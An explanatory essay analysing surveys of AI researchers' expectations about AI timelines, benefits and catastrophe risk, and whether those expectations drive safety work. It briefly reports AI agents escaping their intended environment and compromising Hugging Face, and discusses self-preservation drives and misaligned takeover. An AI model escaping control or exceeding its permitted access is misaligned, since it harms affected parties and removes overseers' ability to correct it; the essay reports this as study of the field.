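# How AI researchers' expectations shape their investment in safety

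## Expectations, safety investment, and the possible links between them

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence reliable, controllable and harmless. Some AI researchers do it full time, some do a little alongside other work, and others do none. Researchers also disagree about how soon AI will match human abilities, how much good it will do, and whether it could end in catastrophe. An obvious guess is that the ones who do safety research are those who fear a catastrophe.

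Researchers' expectations about AI may not affect how much they invest in safety. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), a paper by an academic AI researcher, describes colleagues who expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but who "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". This is one person's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that people act on their beliefs. Where expectations and investment do match, working on safety may have shaped the expectations, or something else may have shaped both.

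### Terms

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but precise definitions vary. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, counted any system as AGI if it was better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI physicist that surpassed the best human scientists but was extremely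 expensive to run could meet Field's definition but would not meet the institute's. Two researchers can therefore give dates for AGI that are decades apart while expecting much the same course of events.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Fortune (2026) describes misalignment as a gap between a system's goals or behaviour and its developers' intentions, which may stay hidden until the system gains more autonomy or capability. Field's glossary defines alignment more broadly, in terms of human values and interests. An AI system that helped its developer rig an election would be aligned in the narrower sense but not in the broader one. Safety research includes alignment and other work, such as finding ways to monitor a system that nobody has managed to align.

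An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. P(doom), a term that began partly as a joke, is a person's stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. Field reports estimates ranging from effectively zero, from the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

These numbers are hard to compare. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly. People also leave out the period they have in mind and whether they are assuming that AGI is built at all. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI this century, and a 50% chance that AGI, if built, leads to catastrophe before the century ends. Her P(doom) is 50% if she assumes AGI is built, and 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, if she does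 not (leaving aside catastrophes from lesser AI). Someone who saw only the 50% figure would think she was an alarmist, while the 10% figure alone might make them wonder why she does safety work on systems she doubts will exist.

### The three parts of an outlook

A researcher's outlook on AI consists of three expectations: how fast capabilities will grow, how large the benefits will be, and how likely catastrophe is. The everyday term "AI optimist" does not distinguish among them.

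Maya and Tom are two hypothetical AI researchers. Maya expects AGI within five years, thinks it will cure most diseases, and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%. Tom doubts that he will live to see AGI, expects modest gains in office productivity, and puts the chance of catastrophe below one in a thousand. Maya is far more hopeful than Tom about what AI can do, but she is also more pessimistic about its risks, which gives her more reason to invest in safety.

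Maya's combination is common enough to have produced a public statement. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that AI could help create a "dramatically better future" and that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. It also warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. We can't tell from the signatures how much weight each person gives to each claim.

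The three parts can also affect one another. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel of AI experts about slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and about rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, which need not be existential. The expected benefits rise too. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 85 years by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Someone who starts to expect faster progress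 may therefore become both more hopeful and more frightened, and a survey about dates alone will miss both changes.

Researchers may also worry about harms other than catastrophe. One of Field's respondents thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways"; another named slow structural harms such as inequality and the erosion of a shared view of the world. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly because they thought the public debate focused too much on extreme promises and threats. A researcher with a P(doom) near zero may still work hard to make AI less harmful. Whether a survey counts that work as safety research depends on how it defines the term.

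### What counts as investment

Safety investment is effort spent on making AI safe, and people make it at three levels.

A researcher's most direct investment in safety is their own time. A machine-learning researcher can spend the next year making a model faster, or spend it on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise and evaluate systems that have become more capable than their supervisors. Researchers also choose where to work. In *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Chivers (2026) reported in September that a researcher had quit Anthropic with a warning that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Such a choice is hard to count as more or less investment in safety, because one worried researcher might leave a lab to avoid speeding it up, while another, just as worried, might join it to make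 its models safer.

Last, organisations can invest in safety by delaying development, as well as by committing money, staff and computing power. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lab that pauses loses ground to its competitors, though the pause may not appear in any safety budget. OpenAI's pause followed an incident, so it is weak evidence of what the company's leaders had expected beforehand.

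Stated priorities differ from revealed priorities, which are those for which people give up time, pay or a lead over competitors. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That agreement is a stated priority, since it requires no sacrifice.

### Four ways to get the same correlation

If a survey finds that people who do safety research are more worried about AI than people who do not, at least four processes could explain the difference.

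Researchers' expectations may influence what they choose to work on. A researcher who becomes convinced that catastrophe is a live possibility may switch to safety, but only if she also thinks that the work would help, that she is suited to it, and that somebody will pay her to do it. Greater worry therefore doesn't always lead to more safety work. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99% may conclude that nothing will help, while someone who puts it at 2% may consider that reason enough to build a career in safety. Expected timelines also matter, since someone who expects AGI in three years has little reason to start a five-year doctorate in alignment.

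Researchers may also have chosen employers, or employers may have chosen researchers, according to outlook, without anyone changing their mind. This selection effect can be large. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 50 of whom are worried, and 30 of the worried ones resign. The worried share falls from 50% to 29% (20 of the remaining 70). An outsider who compared the two staff surveys might conclude that working at the lab had made people less worried. In this example, outlook affected where people worked, but nobody's outlook changed.

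Audiences can be self-selected in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of people attending an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median attendee put the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%. The median answer to a similar question in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend and partly to differences in population, wording, answer format and date.

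In the third case, researchers' jobs change their expectations. Some of this is ordinary learning. Lab employees see unreleased models and may find them more impressive, or more manageable, than outsiders suppose. Some of it may be motivated reasoning, in which people reach a belief partly because it is comfortable or profitable to hold. People who build AI are more comfortable doing so if they think it is safe. Safety researchers are also susceptible, since their funding and standing depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

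Finally, a third factor may influence both researchers' outlook and their choice of work. The most likely one is exposure to arguments about AI risk. A student who joins her friends' reading group on alignment may become more worried and also meet someone who is hiring. Her worry and her job would then go together even if neither had caused the other. Professional culture could instead reduce both worry and safety work. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* traces academics' distaste for speculation to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for promising too much. Training that values rigorous results today over predictions could make a young academic slower to forecast a catastrophe and less inclined to study systems that do not exist yet.

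These processes can all operate at once, and on the same person.

### Why one survey cannot tell them apart

Most studies of AI researchers' expectations survey people once, with no record of their earlier views. Field's survey, for example, measured beliefs, jobs and knowledge at the same time. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Answers also varied with knowledge. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

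Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. That is possible, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it than people who think the worry is silly. Safety researchers may also have picked up the vocabulary at work. Most of those in the sample came through one Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which presumably attracts people who already took the subject seriously. The sample included about ten safety researchers at most, and only about a tenth of the experts Field emailed replied. Some of the associations are also weak. For example, familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue sub-goals such as self-preservation whatever their main goal, had a correlation of −0.23 with agreement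 with the "overstated" statement, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

An experiment can avoid the problem by assigning at random what each person receives, and Field ran one. Each respondent read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to distinguish from noise. This is weak evidence that arguments do not matter. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years among colleagues who talk about risk. Field also measured opinions immediately after the reading, and a change of project would take months to show.

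Researchers can't be assigned to jobs at random, so the best substitute is to record their views before they change jobs. Suppose 200 engineers write down their forecasts this year and 40 of them later join a frontier lab. If those 40 were already less worried than the rest, selection is at work. If they began equally worried and diverged after joining, the job may have changed their views. If the gap disappears when we compare engineers who had heard the same arguments from similar friends, a third factor probably explains it. If engineers raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe before moving into safety research, that suggests their expectations influenced the move, though an event such as an alarming new model might have caused both changes.

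The Forecasting Research Institute designed its panel to run for three years, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that asking the same people repeatedly may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. The institute twice asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale of technological importance that runs up to 10. Over the nine months between the two surveys, the experts' average rose by just 0.2. Yet among the 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Two surveys of different people would have shown the small rise in the average but missed nearly all of these individual changes. To learn how such changes affect safety investment, researchers would also have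 to record each panellist's employer and projects alongside the forecasts, and keep surveying panellists after they change jobs.

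## What surveys show about researchers' expectations

In January 2024, news outlets reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that had asked researchers similar questions in 2016 and 2022. The results appeared in a journal nearly two years later as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. By then, other teams had asked AI researchers different questions, and some of their results seem to contradict the 5% figure.

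### Where the 5% comes from

The AI Impacts team tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in a preprint that the team had 18,459 working email addresses and offered participants $50 each. In October 2023, the team received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

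Nearly all respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would exist one day and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received a more direct question, chosen at random from three, about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

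| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

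The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, as in the second row. "The typical researcher says 5%" and "researchers say 16% on average" are both accurate, but neither shows how widely the answers varied.

The wording also affected the answers. The median in the last row is twice the median in the second, even though the probability should be no higher, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. The team randomly assigned the two questions to different people, and the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps people find an outcome easier to picture when the question includes a cause.

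The top row is also odd, because its mean is the lowest of the four. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and respondents were asked to assume that the machines exist, so the mean should be higher unless they mostly fear weaker AI. It may be lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which left less for the extreme ones. These answers are good evidence that the typical author does not regard the risk of an AI catastrophe as negligible, though not for any exact figure.

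Respondents might also have written 5% when they meant something far smaller. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. The low estimates came from people who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and who answered in the form "1 in X".

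Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone who means 0.0001% would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or more. She adds that people who had thought more about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. The 5% is therefore unlikely to be a slip, but only an experiment on researchers could show whether the respondents would have chosen a lower number after seeing the lightning example.

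### When researchers expect human-level AI

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast of 1,714 respondents gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2047. Another 774 respondents estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to do the job better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116.

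Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the two dates are about 70 years apart. The dates should be close, because jobs are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The people who forecast full automation of jobs had first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought practical obstacles to mind. Only the group asked about tasks was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

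The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave the number of years until high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible, and their combined forecast put the 50% point 17 years away. Others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 20 years, and their combined forecast put the 50% point at 34 years. This makes it harder to explain researchers' choices by their timelines, because someone who would say 2040 in one format and 2057 in the other may not have a settled date to plan a career around.

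In a 2024 survey from University College London, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of AI researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. They also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The two questions measure different things, and a researcher can hold both views if she expects AGI to arrive eventually by some other route.

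According to *Introducing LEAP*, the 2025 announcement of the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. A reader who checked the underlying report argued that the announcement had misreported the answers to this question, so both figures should be read with some caution.

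### Why "how likely?" and "what worries you most?" get different answers

O'Donovan and colleagues in London invited 99,516 randomly selected researchers with AI papers on the preprint site arXiv to take a survey, and chose not to ask them for probabilities. The team analysed 4,260 responses, collected from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Of these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a survey of the British public that the team used for comparison, the figures were 57% and 28%.

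The researchers also answered an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Malicious use came first (10.6%), then misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of answers fell under existential risk.

That share depends partly on how the team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although most definitions of existential risk include a permanent loss of human control. Adding both categories would bring the total to at most 8.4%, which is still a small minority.

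Responsible AI UK's article on the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, contrasts the result with the alarm of some computer scientists and calls it "a very different story". The two surveys are compatible, though, because the 5% is a median estimate of the probability of extinction and the 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and all thought that AI-generated disinformation was already damaging elections, their median in the AI Impacts survey would be 5%. In the London survey, they might all name disinformation, and the share naming existential risk would then be zero.

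The AI Impacts respondents behind the 5% figure also put misinformation first when asked about concern. In the survey, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues report that 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% for AI that helps dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A powerful AI system whose badly set goals cause a catastrophe ranked seventh of the eleven for extreme concern.

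A 5% chance of human extinction amounts to an expected loss of about 400 million lives. Anyone who did that calculation would probably put extinction at the top of their worries, but few of the London respondents put it there. They may give more weight to harms that are already happening, feel that a distant catastrophe is somebody else's job, or not hold any such probability firmly. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, but the explanations have different consequences for safety work. A researcher who believes the 5% figure but thinks the problem is somebody else's job might change her mind if a colleague offered her a project, while one who made up the number for a questionnaire would have less reason to.

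Researchers can also see a real danger and think most worried people have misunderstood it. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of respondents to the question said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

### High hopes and high fears together

Many researchers think AI could bring either great benefits or great harm. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought a good long-run outcome was more likely than a bad one, but 48% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Among those who thought a bad outcome was more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

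Bao and colleagues (2025) looked for such combinations directly. Their study, as summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, surveyed 2,352 AI scientists with a response rate of about 8%, close to the London team's own. It used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their pattern of answers, so that someone who scores high on both risk and benefit is not averaged into the middle. The largest group of scientists, 41%, was "ambivalent", meaning they saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Scientists were also more often positive about AI (21%, compared with 4% of the public) and less often sceptical (10%, compared with 25%).

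For its 2025 survey, the Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts how positive they felt about AI's effects on various parts of society. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the experts were more optimistic than the American public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

Researchers disagree about how fast they want AI to progress. The AI Impacts team asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. Most avoided the extremes, with 5% choosing "much slower" and 16% "much faster".

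### Who answered, and who did not

Most of the people invited to each of these surveys did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results overstate how worried the field is.

AI Impacts separates two ways this could happen. One is that people start the survey, dislike the questions about extinction and leave. This can't have had much effect, because 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Grace also works out a worst case, in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried respondents, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the direct question about extinction. The true median would then be the answer that now appears at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

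No such calculation is possible for the 85% who never responded. If all of them would have answered 0%, the true median would be zero. The evidence against a large bias is indirect. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the payment gave people without strong opinions a reason to take part. The team also compared response rates across groups. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People whose first degree was from Asia also responded less often, and those who did gave higher estimates of risk, so their lower response rate would have reduced the overall estimate.

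Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause.

Some people decline surveys because of their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a quick way to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she does not usually answer strangers who email her asking for more work. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggests that the respondents may therefore be more junior than the field as a whole. Even if so, Grace and colleagues found that seniority made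 little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Mitchell also objects that the survey team left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. The comparison by seniority does not answer that objection, because researchers who publish only at those conferences were not invited.

The London survey is more vulnerable to non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who began the survey. The responses they analysed come to 4.3% of the invitations, close to the 4% that AI Impacts gives. They did not pay respondents, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. A low response rate does not show which way the results lean. It would matter most here if people who worry about extinction were unusually likely or unlikely to answer a survey about AI and society.

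The two surveys also sampled different groups. AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at prestigious machine-learning venues. The London team's list included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, and 77% of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations. These different samples may explain some of the difference in results.

### The dispute over the questions

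Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that machines will be able to outperform people at everything. He is right that this assumption is contestable, but it cannot explain the 5% median, because the three direct questions about extinction did not include it and their medians were at least as high.

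More seriously, Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and the survey did not ask them to justify their answers. Grace largely accepts this. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she describes the forecasts as rough guesses from people who often give inconsistent answers, and says they call for more dedicated analysis. She defends the survey on the grounds that many people had assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Thousands of rough guesses are enough to show that this is false, even if they are a bad guide to the true risk.

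Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction, what it would be capable of, or when this would happen. Respondents who gave the same number may therefore have had different events in mind. Grace partly agrees. The direct questions combine extinction with severe disempowerment, and some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, so literal extinction could account for only a small share of the 5%. The questions don't support the headlines about AI wiping out humanity.

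O'Donovan and colleagues object to the whole approach of asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that it treats researchers as experts with privileged access to the future and hides their uncertainty and disagreements. They also say that the AI Impacts survey leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk, which seems too strong given its question about eleven scenarios. The criticism about hidden disagreement applies better to the headlines than to the paper, which shows the individual answers of 800 respondents, from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism.

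AI Impacts has its own criticisms of the London team's survey. Grace notes that it had a lower response rate, and that the team excluded about 20% of completed surveys and did not report any attempt to measure non-response bias. She also calls the team's choice of population opaque. That is hard to reconcile with the team's 2026 paper, which sets out the subject categories, dates and random selection.

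Some critics suspect that AI Impacts' funders influence its surveys. The organisation has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Grace answers that such research is easy to fund, so there is little to gain from pleasing any funder, and that much of the money went on paying respondents to reduce bias. Funders could still influence which topics get surveyed, but the questions and anonymised data are public, so critics can check the analysis.

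Expectations can affect safety work even when they are wrong, since a researcher can leave a job over a groundless fear. Their accuracy, the subject of much of this argument, therefore hardly matters here. It matters more whether respondents held their beliefs before the survey and would act on them. Only 10% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, and people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. Grace cites this as evidence that campaigners did not produce the result, and it does support her. It also suggests that many respondents came up with a number on the spot, in a survey that took about 15 minutes.

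### What safety leaders expect

People who work on existential risk have presumably thought about it for longer. In February 2026, before an invitation-only meeting called the Summit on Existential Security, attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in the AI Impacts survey, and the highest was 95%.

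As with the Harvard audience, the gap mainly reflects the group surveyed, leaders in a field that people tend to enter because they think the risk is high. The median respondent also gave a 50% chance that AGI, defined as AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025, would arrive by 2033. That is a lower bar than the "every task" definition in the AI Impacts survey, so the 14 years between 2033 and that survey's 2047 reflect the different definitions and survey dates as well as a different outlook. Respondents who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

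Attendees' spending priorities were less predictable. They rated whether the community working on these risks should put more or fewer resources into each one, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was +0.78 for people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. The average was −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI, the danger most associated with the field. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

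Attendees also chose up to three kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy ranked near the top. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen.

These people still care about alignment. The question was about the next unit of effort, and someone can consider misaligned AI the greatest danger while thinking other problems have been more neglected. In memos for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people rather than money.

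### How old the answers are

Most of these answers predate the events of 2026. The AI Impacts responses are from October 2023 and the London responses from the summer of 2024. Bao and colleagues and Pew published in 2025, and the safety leaders answered in February 2026. In September 2026, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Later that month, Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* described how a series of incidents and warnings had moved the risk of self-improving AI to the centre of public debate.

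Prominent warnings do not show that the typical researcher has changed their mind. The closest precedent is the period between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters warned about AI. The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. But the median probability given to AI advances causing human extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. On a question about five possible outcomes, the mean probability of an extremely bad one fell from 14% to 9%.

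Researchers who saw AI improve faster than they had expected forecast earlier dates but did not become much more afraid. The events of 2026 may have had a different effect, because they included both rapid progress and AI systems escaping their developers' control. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and Grace described the results as "coming soon" when the 2023 paper appeared in the journal, but those results would also predate the incidents.

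## Whether more worried researchers support and do more safety work

In 2016, 47% of the AI researchers who took the first AI Impacts survey thought AI safety research should have a higher priority. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 68% agreed (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% of 1,329 respondents agreed.

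The three surveys did not all define safety research the same way. The 2016 definition covered work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. Its examples included research on long-term existential risks, making algorithms easier for people to interpret, and policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits. Zhang and colleagues described safety as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. An engineer who only wants more reliable software could support that. Zhang and colleagues warn that the new wording may explain some of the rise from 47% to 68%.

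A change in the definition of safety research can't explain the 2023 result. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents the 2016 definition and others the same text with one extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. The two groups answered almost identically. Support for safety research therefore grew a great deal between 2016 and 2023, at least among people who publish at these conferences and answer surveys.

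### Supporting safety research without much fear

Many of the 70% cannot have been very worried about extinction. In the same survey, 47% of those who were asked directly put the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Even if every one of them wanted more safety research, another 23% of respondents must have wanted it while putting the risk below 10%. That is more than two in five of the less worried group. (Different respondents answered the two questions, but the survey team assigned them at random.)

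This makes sense given the definition, since someone who dismisses the risk of extinction may still want AI systems that people can interpret. The question was also easy to say yes to, because it asked how much "society" should prioritise safety research relative to its current priority. Nobody had to say what should receive less attention or offer to do the work. A researcher who wanted safety to grow from 1% of the field to 2% gave the same answer as one who wanted it to grow to 20%.

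Respondents were less enthusiastic when the question was closer to their own choice of project. Grace and colleagues summarized for some of them an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system will do exactly what people ask, even when the result isn't what they intended. Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. A researcher might hold all three views because she thinks the problem is too hard to make progress on, or that it will be easier to study once more advanced systems exist.

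In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, but only 15% described themselves as "very familiar (worked on the topic)", the highest level of familiarity offered. The comparison is rough, since some people who had worked on safety may have chosen a lower option out of modesty. Still, most supporters of safety research had apparently not done any, even under a broad definition.

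In the same survey, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. They were predicting what they would do in a hypothetical case, and many of those who would threaten to resign would stay. Weapons work is also much more clear-cut than catastrophic risk, because an employee can see that her company has signed a weapons contract but may never be sure that its next model is dangerous.

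### Tools and agents

In a 2025 survey, Field asked respondents to rate nine statements about beliefs that might explain why some researchers worry and others do not. Field based the statements on the objections to AI safety that came up most often in 42 interviews with AI experts.

Respondents who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. They tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about safety research. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". People with the opposite outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", believed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They knew more about safety concepts and were more likely to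 work as safety researchers.

Respondents were especially clearly divided on the statement that we can always turn off our AIs if they behave badly. Those who wanted to build AGI soon rated it 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who thought we should never build AGI rated it 1.8.

Field's claim that the experts cluster into two worldviews goes beyond the evidence. The analysis identified pairs of answers that rose and fell together, and the diagram of the two worldviews includes only the statements with the strongest correlations. Height and weight also rise together, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy type and a short, light type. Most of the 111 respondents could have held views between the two.

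The comparisons between professions are weaker still, because they appear to be based on just seven safety researchers and fourteen people in industry. These sample sizes are inferred from Field's nine averages for each group, which, to within rounding, are all multiples of one-seventh for safety researchers and one-fourteenth for industry.

With that caution, industry respondents agreed more on average than academics or safety researchers that catastrophic risks are overstated. But they agreed the least that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time (1.86, compared with 2.14 for safety researchers). That difference is far too small to mean anything in groups of this size, but the industry respondents clearly did not regard safety research as a nuisance.

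The whole sample shows the same pattern more reliably. 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but only 17% agreed that safety work often wastes time, so at least 26% agreed with the first statement but not the second. Similarly, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 20% thought this while also thinking the risks are overstated.

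### Does learning about safety make people worry?

Field found that many experts did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. For scalable oversight the figure was 58%, and for instrumental convergence it was 63%. (The paper's abstract gives the impression that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

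However, ignorance of specialist terms is common in any field. In the same survey, 41% were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields and 43% with empirical risk minimisation, two terms Field took from Stanford machine-learning courses. Experts still knew less about safety concepts than about machine learning.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts, which Field takes as a sign that better communication could reduce scepticism. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so by the same reasoning a sceptic could argue that they worry because they don't understand how AI systems work. The correlations alone don't establish either conclusion.

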